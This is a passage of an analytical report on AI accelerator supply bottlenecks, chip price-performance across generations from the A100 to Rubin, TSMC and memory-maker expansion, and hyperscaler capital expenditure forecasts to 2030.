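Memory supply tightened as packaging constraints eased. The same four companies' share of HBM, measured in dollars, rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. New chips needed far more of it. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100. US export controls also cut off Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM before the rules took effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes advanced logic as a less severe constraint in those years. AI used only about a tenth of it,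 so AI chip designers could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers.

That slack is now running out. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving to 3 nm at the same time, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI demand to equal 86% of 3 nm output in 2027. In March 2026 they ranked 3 nm wafers as the tightest constraint, followed by memory, and said the packaging constraint was easing.

Estimates of the CoWoS packaging shortage differ. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* describes a deficit of 25% to 30% lasting through 2027, whereas TrendForce expected the gap to shrink from 20% to 10% during 2026. Packaging and wafers can be short at the same time, since some of the customers waiting for packaging couldn't get the wafers anyway. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its 3 nm output because any extra would go unused.

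By October, Patel was emphasizing substrates. At a conference that month, he named them among the most critical constraints, along with memory, according to Li (李) in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析* (2026). Japanese substrate makers have been slow to expand. Second Order by TKN's *Semiconductors Stack* (2026) identifies glass cloth, a material used in substrates, as the bottleneck, and reports that Nvidia and Tesla are funding new substrate lines at Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Neither the formula above nor Epoch AI's supply shares include substrates, so both can overestimate output.

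For 2028 onward, Patel's March forecast was that EUV machines would become the limit. His calculation runs as follows:

1. One gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM.
2. Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or nearly 600,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore occupies about 3.5 machines for a year.
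4. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines early in 2026. ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700.
5. Used only for AI, 700 machines could support 200 gigawatts of new chips a year.

Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States in 2026, so this ceiling leaves room for much growth. It limits that growth if phones and PCs keep a large share of the machines and several AI companies build on the scale they have discussed. OpenAI's Sam Altman alone wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, a quarter of the ceiling.

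Patel's calculation leaves out improvements in the machines' speed, which would raise the ceiling. It also overstates the ceiling by counting machines delivered in 2030 as though they worked all year, when ASML ships each one in pieces and spends many months reassembling and testing it.

Chipmakers could avoid part of the EUV limit by making accelerators at older 7 nm fabs. Patel's interviewer pointed out that a Blackwell is only about three times as fast as the 7 nm A100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Patel replied that the gap is wider in practice, because slower chips have to split a model into more pieces and exchange more data. He cited a 20-fold difference between Hopper and Blackwell in running some models. But those two generations use nearly the same manufacturing process, so the difference comes mostly from better design and networking, some of which Nvidia could use in 7 nm chips.

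| Period | Tightest step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging | Four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity (Epoch AI) |
| Late 2025 | HBM | The same four used 97% of supply (Epoch AI) |
| 2026 | 3 nm wafers, then memory; substrates added by October | SemiAnalysis |
| 2027 | 3 nm wafers and memory | AI demand at 86% of 3 nm output (SemiAnalysis) |
| 2028 to 2030 | EUV machines | Patel's March forecast; in October he thought supply limits could last until 2028 |

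### TSMC's expansion

TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom, and its capex did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, about three years after the boom began. According to LongPort, TSMC spent $40.9 billion in 2025 and first planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026. By October 2026 the plan was $60 billion to $64 billion, about 50% more than in 2025. That month TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but did not change its capex budget (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

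On its earnings call on October 15, TSMC said it had nearly 20 plants under construction. It plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six more abroad. Zhang (张), in *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese-language record of the call, gives the dates when new 3 nm fabs will start volume production:

- **Tainan, Taiwan:** the first half of 2027, with another fab following in the first half of 2028.
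- **Arizona:** the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned.
- **Japan:** 2028.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, so new 3 nm fabs at this stage suggest that demand has far exceeded its plans. It is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which increases 3 nm output sooner than new fabs would but leaves less capacity for 5 nm customers.

New 2 nm capacity will at first increase accelerator supply indirectly, because phone makers that move to it will free 3 nm wafers. TSMC expects annual output of its 2 nm family to more than double in 2027, and Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) cites a company target of 70% annual growth in 2 nm-class capacity through 2028. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* reported early in 2026 that customers had already reserved nearly all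 2 nm capacity into 2027 and beyond.

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on a call that the gap between supply and demand was still large. Yicai's October 2026 report quotes him as saying that customers keep raising their requests while TSMC expands, so he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (Park (박), 2026) reports a firmer statement from the same call, that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

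TSMC sent teams to US data-center sites to check whether construction and power supplies were keeping up with customers' orders.

### Memory makers and ordinary memory

HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for the same factories. Chiam and colleagues estimate that each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with the HBM4 generation. By their figures, HBM makes up about 9% of the bits customers want in 2026. At three times the wafer capacity per bit, it would use more than a fifth of the wafers.

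The result is a severe shortage of the memory in phones, PCs and ordinary servers. In July, Patel said memory prices had risen fourfold, according to Zhang's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈* (2026). By November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said they had risen six- or sevenfold and that buyers might not get supplies even at those prices, according to Sean's *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin* (2026). AI companies pay these prices too, because their servers also contain a lot of ordinary memory. Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026) gives Patel's estimate that memory will account for 30% of the largest technology companies' capex in 2026.

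High prices for ordinary DRAM have also weakened the incentive to make more HBM. HBM used to be much more profitable, but Chiam and colleagues say ordinary DRAM now earns margins close to or above those on existing HBM contracts. Accelerator companies that want a larger share of memory wafers will probably have to pay more in their 2027 contracts.

Lower phone sales could slightly increase accelerator output. If memory prices led phone makers to give up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubins, provided Nvidia could get the memory for them. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer device shipments to fall by only 10% to 15%. A 10% fall would reduce DRAM demand by about 3%, and they think memory makers have already planned for a decline of this size.

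New memory fabs will take longer. Micron's first new fab in Idaho should start processing wafers around mid-2027. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told the October conference that new cleanrooms would begin to open in 2027, with more capacity following in 2028 and 2029. SK hynix and Samsung are also investing heavily in HBM. Epoch AI cites reports that customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and EUV machines, so these customers evidently expect the shortage to last.

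### Why a fab ordered in 2027 adds little before 2029

Suppose a chipmaker orders a fab in January 2027. If building and equipping it takes 24 to 36 months, the fab will process its first production wafers between January 2029 and January 2030. Each wafer then spends several months in the fab, and turning the dies into finished accelerators takes about ten more weeks. Even on the fastest schedule, the first accelerators would be ready around the middle of 2029, and the fab would need more time to reach full output.

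Faster ways to add capacity depend on existing buildings. Global Semi Research describes a refit at TSMC's Fab 15B that should add 25,000 wafers a month of 3 nm capacity within a year, because the cleanroom and workforce are already there. Chiam and colleagues say a lack of cleanroom space prevents TSMC from adding more 3 nm lines, so it can't repeat such refits many times. Rasgon thought chipmakers across the industry could raise spending on equipment in 2026 from about $120 billion to $155 billion by using existing fabs more intensively, but that forecasts above $200 billion were too optimistic.

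These delays also explain why the bottleneck keeps moving. Manufacturers can expand packaging relatively quickly, so the packaging shortage eased first. The remaining shortages are in steps where suppliers waited for firm orders before building. Many of those orders came only in late 2025 and early 2026, when Broadcom, Nvidia and the large cloud companies signed long-term contracts. Most of the capacity these contracts paid for will therefore start producing in 2028.

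Technology analysts Ben Bajarin and Jay Goldberg debated the outlook for chip supply on the podcast *The Circuit* in September 2026. Bajarin expects the shortage to be worst in 2027, with demand still 5% to 10% above supply in 2028. Goldberg expects a glut, as in past semiconductor cycles, when manufacturers all expanded at once, the new capacity arrived together, and customers cancelled their duplicate orders. He counts seven memory plants being built by Micron alone.

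The two disagree mainly about demand and prices, and both expect a large increase in manufacturing capacity in 2028. A glut that year would not stop most of the fabs that could supply chips in 2030, because their owners will already have ordered them. But the owners could leave the buildings partly empty until prices recovered, then buy the remaining machines.

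## How much computing power a dollar buys in each chip generation

Factory capacity limits how many accelerators can be built by 2030, but a forecast based on budgets also needs an assumption about how much computing power a dollar will buy. That amount depends heavily on whether the dollar pays for a chip or for a working data center.

Price-performance for the chip alone counts only its purchase price. For a whole installation, the cost also includes the chip's share of the servers, networking, building, and power and cooling equipment:

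**installation price-performance = chip speed ÷ (chip price + other costs per chip)**

These other costs can be much larger than the price of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e of computing power and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100e. Its Trainium2 chips cost Amazon about $4,000 each, or $6,000 per H100e. On those figures, the chips account for only about $4 billion of the $35 billion.

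Much of the remaining cost depends on how many watts the chips draw, so a cheap chip that uses a lot of power per operation loses some of its advantage once installed. Amazon's Trainium2 draws about 500 watts, while Nvidia's B300 draws 1,400 watts and costs about $42,000. The chips alone cost $17,000 per H100e with B300s and $6,000 with Trainium2s. If the other costs come to $29 per watt of chip power, half of what the New Carlisle figures imply, the installed cost per H100e is about $33,000 with B300s and $28,000 with Trainium2s, which removes most of Amazon's price advantage.

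Epoch AI finds that the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. If that continues, buildings and power equipment will account for about the same share of spending as before, and the cost of an installed H100e will fall about as fast as the cost of the chip.

### The trend and its units

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar across chip generations has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. That is growth of 32% a year, close to the 30% used in the first section. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds faster growth since 2023, at 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter through the end of 2025, it divides the total performance of all chips sold by the total paid for them, so the most widely bought chips count the most.

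The 49% rate is adjusted for inflation. The unadjusted rate, 45%, is better to combine with capex forecasts, since companies don't adjust those for inflation.

Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The confidence interval reflects how far the 12 quarterly values scatter around a single trend. Those quarters include only one major change of generation, so they are weak evidence of whether the next one will bring as large a gain.

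The choice of unit also raises the estimate. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For most chips, the result is the same at any precision, because halving the precision doubles the speed. But the B300 is three times as fast at 4-bit precision as at 8-bit, and Epoch AI's figure for it reflects the 4-bit speed. Refitting the same quarterly data with the B300's 8-bit speed lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year and leaves almost no improvement between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

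The 40% rate is better for a forecast in H100e because that is an 8-bit measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of headline figures, gives only the 49% rate.

The rise in 8-bit speed per dollar also helps explain how computing power sold could grow 2.7× during 2025 when capex grew only 70%, as described in the first section. In Epoch AI's data, spending on chips rose 63% that year after inflation and 8-bit speed per dollar rose about 68%, which together give growth of about 2.7× (1.63 × 1.68).

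### The generations compared

The table uses the chip designers' published peak speeds, without sparsity. Prices are in 2025 dollars and are either Epoch AI's estimates or calculated from its performance-per-dollar figures. Nvidia sells Blackwell GPUs in eight-GPU servers and in racks of 72, which it calls GB200 and GB300. The Blackwell columns describe the rack versions, which are slightly faster. For comparison, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the server version of the B200 at 9,000 teraFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic.

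| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin | TPUv7 | Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 2,307 | 667 |
| 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 624 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 4,614 | 1,299 |
| 4-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 1,248 | None | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | None | None |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 186 | 288 | 288 | 192 | 96 |
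| Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 | Not published | 500 |
| Estimated price | $13,000 | $26,000 | $37,000 | $42,000 | No estimate | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| 8-bit gigaFLOP/s per dollar | 48 | 76 | 135 | 119 | – | 385 | 325 |
| 8-bit teraFLOP/s per watt | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.6–9.7 | – | 2.6 |

The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds apply only to whole-number arithmetic, which limits their use in training. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 teraFLOP/s for Rubin in 4-bit inference.

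On paper, the B300 is slightly worse value than the B200 for 8-bit training because it costs more. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) reports that the B300 generation has 1.5 times the computing performance of standard Blackwell, but that gain applies only to 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 also has much more memory, which is particularly useful for inference.

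Rubin is 1.6× as fast as the B300 at 16 bits and 3.5× as fast at 8 bits. It would deliver more 8-bit speed per dollar than the B300 at any price below about $147,000, but at 16 bits the price would have to be below about $67,000. Each Rubin will count as nearly 9 H100e, so world totals in H100e will jump as shipments grow, even though developers who still train partly in 16-bit will gain much less.

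Epoch AI estimates that leading chips' energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, or doubles about every 2.7 years. These rates don't match, because doubling every 2.7 years is only 29% a year. Epoch's example fits the lower rate, since the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, an improvement of roughly 30% a year.

### Where the gains came from, and which can continue

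TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on its 7 nm process and the H100 on its 5 nm family. The number of transistors rose 1.5 times, from 54 billion to 80 billion, but speed more than tripled. The rest of the speedup came from higher clock speeds, a 75% increase in power, and circuits better suited to matrix arithmetic. The price doubled, so speed per dollar rose only about 60%.

The B200 uses nearly the same manufacturing process as the H100 but joins two large dies in one package. The second die accounts for most of its 2.5-fold gain in speed. Adding dies improves price-performance less than speed, because the extra silicon, packaging and memory raise the cost of each chip. The B200 still provides more computing power per dollar than the H100, because Nvidia raised the price by only about 40%.

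Transistor density rises again with Rubin, which has 336 billion transistors compared with Blackwell's 208 billion. This 1.6-fold increase matches Rubin's gain in 16-bit speed. The larger gains at 8 and 4 bits come from Nvidia giving more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic.

Denser transistors can keep contributing to gains through 2030, though more slowly. In 2025 TSMC announced its A14 process for 2028, with about 20% higher density than its 2 nm process. Nvidia also plans to put more dies in each package. Its March 2025 roadmap included a four-die Rubin Ultra in 2027 and ended with the Feynman generation in 2028, so any rate of improvement for 2029 and 2030 is an extrapolation.

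Lower precision has the least room left to improve computation per dollar. AI number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI thinks developers have captured most of the easy gains. Nvidia's H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 from 2016, and about half of that gain comes from comparing the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed.

Lower vendor margins could raise price-performance sharply, but only once. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit. If competition reduced that share to 60%, the margin Epoch AI assumes for Broadcom, a chip with the same production cost would sell for 37.5% less. Buyers would get 60% more speed per dollar, equal to almost two years of improvement at the long-run rate.

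Buyers can get part of this gain by switching to custom chips. In the table, a TPUv7 offers more than three times the B300's 8-bit speed per dollar, but that figure uses the price Google pays Broadcom, and Google's customers will pay more. Tests that use rates closer to market costs find a smaller difference. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports up to 50% better performance per dollar for the TPUv7 than for the B200 and B300 when running one 8-bit model. For Amazon's newer Trainium3, *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar, although Nvidia's system began responding sooner.

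### Why inference needs another measure

Memory bandwidth often limits inference. A chip serving few users at once performs only one or two operations per byte it reads, though its design allows for 200 to 300, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*.

Bandwidth has historically improved more slowly than computing speed. An older hardware survey reproduced on Longterm Wiki found that bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and computing speed every 2.3 years. Bandwidth on Nvidia's chips has since grown faster, rising 11-fold from the A100 to Rubin, or doubling about every 1.7 years. But low-precision computing speed rose at least 56-fold over the same period, so the gap widened.

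Agents put even more strain on memory. An agent working on a long task rereads most of the same context at every step, so the system saves intermediate results in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. SemiAnalysis notes that long sessions can fill the high-bandwidth memory, so the system then has to move these caches efficiently between chips and into cheaper memory.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, the serving index from the first section, is meant to account for this. Li (2026) introduced the index, which models a fixed workload and expresses the results in units of one GB300, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives the index's main results. A GB300 provides about 25 times the agentic inference capacity of an H100, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times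 as high. It also provides about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server, mainly because a GB300 rack connects 72 GPUs directly.

A fair comparison needs a fixed workload because operators can trade response speed for total output. In a November 2026 test by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, one Rubin system produced about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second while serving 1,536 requests at once. Each user received only 32 tokens per second, and the slowest tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five simultaneous requests, the first token arrived almost immediately and each user received 161 tokens per second, but total output fell to about 800 tokens per second.

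Nvidia's own comparisons also vary with the workload, so no single ratio can convert a forecast of chip sales into a forecast of AI services. TechBriefly reports that the GB300 delivers up to 50 times the output per megawatt of the Hopper generation for fast responses. On another test, Nvidia reports an advantage of up to 15 times over the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a 24-fold difference.

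Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, on this index, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6×. Agentic capacity may not keep growing faster than 8-bit capacity. If the world had started that year with only H100s, adding enough GB300s to raise 8-bit capacity 2.6× would have raised agentic capacity about 17×. The much smaller actual increase suggests that Blackwell racks and other chips well suited to inference already provided much of the capacity at the start of the year. Rubin racks will have the same number of GPUs as Blackwell racks, and while Rubin's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the B300's, its memory bandwidth is only 2.75 times as high. Growth in H100e could therefore overstate the gain from Rubin for work limited by memory bandwidth.

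Operators can also increase inference capacity without buying more accelerators. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, in which shared storage for saved context raised output per GPU-hour 3.7×. Without that storage, 60% of the system's work on incoming text was recomputing context it had already processed. WEKA benefits from this result, but the test shows how much capacity poor memory management can waste.

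### Dearer memory and a slower rate of improvement

Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but its price data end that year, before most of the increase in memory prices described in the previous section. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that higher costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. That probably means higher prices.

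Higher memory prices could cancel much of a year's progress. If memory takes 30% of capex, as Patel estimated for 2026, a further 50% rise in its price would make the same installation cost 15% more. A 30% improvement in speed per dollar would then shrink to 13%. The effect would recur in later years only if memory prices kept rising, and it would reverse if they fell. For the average improvement to stay near 15% through 2030, memory prices would have to keep rising or chip designs would have to improve more slowly.

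The next table shows what $100 billion a year would buy at three rates of improvement. It counts only chips and starts from the average price at the end of 2025, about $13,600 per H100e.

| Annual improvement | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.4 million H100e | 8.5 million | 9.7 million | 11.2 million | 12.9 million | 50 million |
| 30% | 7.4 million H100e | 9.6 million | 12.4 million | 16.1 million | 21.0 million | 67 million |
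| 40% | 7.4 million H100e | 10.3 million | 14.4 million | 20.2 million | 28.2 million | 81 million |

If annual improvement in computing power per dollar falls from 30% to 15%, the budget buys 39% less computing power in 2030. The five-year total falls by only about 25%, because the early purchases differ little. To buy as much in 2030 as it would have with 30% annual improvement, a company would need to spend $163 billion that year instead of $100 billion.

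## Cloud capital expenditure and its forecasts to 2030

Most of the money for AI chips comes from a few companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Charles Fitzgerald has tracked these companies' spending for a decade on his blog, Platformonomics.

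The surge in spending began more than a year after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Alphabet's capex barely rose in 2023, from $31 billion to $32 billion. Meta and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, both cut theirs that year, to about $28 billion and $27 billion. Only Microsoft, then OpenAI's main cloud partner, raised its capex sharply, from about $29 billion to $41 billion. The Alphabet figure for 2022 comes from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*. The other figures are calculated from totals and growth rates in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

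| $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | Jan.–Sept. 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Third-quarter growth in a year | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 84 | 135 | 179 | 78.7 | 118% | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 92 | 132 | 51.4 | 114% | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 118 | 45.2 | 30% | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 86 | 34.9 | 80% | 135–145 |
| All four | 251 | 416 | 515 | 210 | 84% | 720–740 |

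Fitzgerald's figures for the third quarter match what three of the companies announced. Alphabet reported $51.4 billion and Microsoft $45.2 billion (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Meta reported $34.91 billion (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026).

Amazon's figure is harder to check. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the 12 months to September, which was $42.4 billion less than its net purchases of property and equipment. Those purchases therefore came to $210.7 billion. Fitzgerald's figures, which also include some leased equipment, add up to about $179 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. To match Amazon's guidance of $220 billion, the fourth quarter would have to be only $41 billion, about half of what Amazon spent in the third. But the guidance covers only cash purchases,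 so the total with leases will probably be higher.

Alphabet must spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 to meet its guidance (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta must spend $49 billion to $59 billion to meet its own, at least 40% more than in its record third quarter. Late deliveries could push some of this spending into 2027. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending figure by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-center capacity.

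### Why the totals differ

Platformonomics puts the four companies' capital expenditure for 2025 at $416 billion. BestBrokers, an investing site whose data Compare the Cloud reports, counts about $411 billion for a group that also includes Oracle. Its total is lower mainly because Platformonomics includes finance leases, under which a company pays for equipment over most of its useful life and accounts for it much like a purchase on credit. Microsoft acquired $29 billion of infrastructure this way in 2025. Platformonomics puts Microsoft's capex at $118 billion, while BestBrokers puts it at $83 billion.

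The companies also treat leases differently in their headline capex figures. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft counts the full value of new finance leases, plus equipment it has received but not yet paid for. For leases, Meta counts only its repayments, while Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases in their figures. If Microsoft and Meta each signed a $10 billion finance lease with repayments spread evenly over five years, Microsoft would add $10 billion to its capex at once, while Meta would add $2 billion a year.

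Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure at nearly half a trillion dollars for 2025. For each company, the total includes cash purchases and new finance leases from regulatory filings.

Differing financial years also make forecasts hard to compare. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their "fiscal 2026" includes much of 2025, when spending was lower. FactSet (2026) expects the five hyperscalers to spend more than $690 billion in cash in fiscal 2026, but puts their guidance for calendar 2026 at close to $800 billion. The higher figure also includes finance leases and customers' prepayments. In July, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) listed two figures for Microsoft's guidance for the same year, $175 billion and $190 billion.

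A company's capex excludes capacity it rents under operating leases. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Other investors will cover the other $33 billion or so, which Meta's capex will never include. FactSet estimates that the five companies have about $820 billion in lease commitments that don't yet appear on their balance sheets. Adding the landlords' spending to the total would capture these buildings, but it would count some equipment twice, because tenants with finance leases also record that equipment as capex.

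Some capex has nothing to do with AI. Amazon spent $38 billion outside AWS in 2025, much of it on warehouses and delivery. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $28 billion outside AWS, or 35% of its total. Its $220 billion plan includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The research firm CreditSights estimates that about 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 will go to AI. Silicon Canals applies this share to the four largest companies' guidance and estimates their AI capex at about $540 billion.

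Analysts also disagree about which companies are hyperscalers. Fitzgerald counts four and mocks Morgan Stanley for counting 11 and Synergy Research for counting 21. MTN Consulting tracks about 20 companies, including Apple, Alibaba and CoreWeave, and puts their 2025 capex at more than $500 billion. That is close to Epoch AI's total for five companies, so including more companies adds surprisingly little.

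### Forecasts for 2027

All four large companies plan to spend more in 2027, but none has given a number. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending is likely to reach $1 trillion. That would be an increase of about 37%, half the growth rate of 2026.

Forecasts for the five hyperscalers are higher, only partly because they include Oracle. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion in 2027, compared with a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends the trend since GPT-4's release in early 2023 to project $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If spending instead grew at the 72% a year Epoch AI found through 2025, it would reach about $1.3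 trillion in 2027.

Cloud capital expenditure has recently run slightly ahead of its trend of 72% growth a year. Epoch AI counted $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which would grow to about $205 billion in the third quarter at that rate. The four largest companies alone spent $210 billion in the third quarter.

The research firm TrendForce forecasts capex for the five hyperscalers plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects the total to rise 60% in 2027, from $957 billion to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Part of the increase will pay for more expensive components rather than more chips. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) cites higher component costs as one reason TrendForce expects AI server revenue to approach $920 billion that year.

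### Forecasts to 2030

Forecasts for 2030 differ in scope, and some give one year's spending while others give a total for several years. The table includes the 2027 forecasts for comparison.

| Date | Forecaster | Scope | Forecast | Basis | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2026 | Fitzgerald | Four US companies | About $1 trillion in 2027 | Annual | Judgment from company guidance |
| Sept. 2026 | Wall Street consensus | Five US companies | $1.1 trillion in 2027 | Annual | Analysts' models of each company |
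| Sept. 2026 | Goldman Sachs | Five US companies | $1.2 trillion in 2027 | Annual | Bank's own estimate |
| June 2026 | Epoch AI | Five US companies | Over $1 trillion in 2027 | Annual | Trend |
| Oct. 2026 | TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | Over $1.5 trillion in 2027 | Annual | Company commitments and equipment costs |
| Sept. 2026 | Wall Street consensus (S&P Global) | Five US companies | $5.3 trillion by 2030 | Cumulative | Analysts' models of each company |
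| June 2026 | JPMorgan | World AI and data centers | $5.5 trillion by 2030 | Probably cumulative | Bank's own estimate |
| July 2026 | Dell'Oro Group | World data centers | Over $3 trillion in 2030 | Annual | Demand by type of customer |
| Undated | Omdia | World data centers | Nearly $1.6 trillion in 2030 | Annual | 17% growth a year from 2025 |
| Nov. 2025 | Nvidia | World AI infrastructure | $3–4 trillion by 2030 | Annual | Vendor's estimate |

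The $5.3 trillion consensus figure in S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) implies that spending almost stops growing after 2027. If the figure covers 2026 to 2030, about $0.8 trillion falls in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, which leaves $3.4 trillion for 2028 to 2030, or about $1.1 trillion a year. FactSet also expects growth to settle at a lower rate within a few years, but notes that analysts have repeatedly raised their estimates and pushed back the date of peak growth. The flat years at the end of the forecast are therefore weak evidence that spending will level off.

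TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026) reports JPMorgan's forecast of $5.5 trillion in global AI infrastructure spending, but does not make clear whether it covers 2030 alone or several years. The figure would be far above every other forecast in the table if it covered only 2030, but as a cumulative total it is low for the whole world, since analysts expect five companies to spend almost as much.

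The research firm Dell'Oro Group forecasts that data-center capital expenditure will surpass $3 trillion by 2030 (*AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*, 2026). Its earlier forecast was $1.7 trillion, as reported in Fibre Systems' *Data centre capex to hit $1.7tn by 2030*. Dell'Oro attributes the increase to companies' guidance, expected growth in data-center power and higher component costs. It estimates spending separately for groups such as large cloud companies, AI developers and ordinary businesses.

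Dell'Oro thinks the four largest US companies could account for about half of the $3 trillion it forecasts for 2030. If their spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, it would need to grow only 14% a year to reach $1.5 trillion in 2030. Dell'Oro is therefore much less bullish about these companies than its total suggests, because it expects faster growth elsewhere.

Omdia's forecast for 2030, which IEEE ComSoc cites, already looks too low. Dell'Oro Group expected world data-center capex to pass $1 trillion in 2026, and growth of about 12% a year from there would be enough to reach Omdia's figure. Nvidia's forecast is close to Dell'Oro's, but Nvidia is a vendor and benefits from optimistic forecasts.

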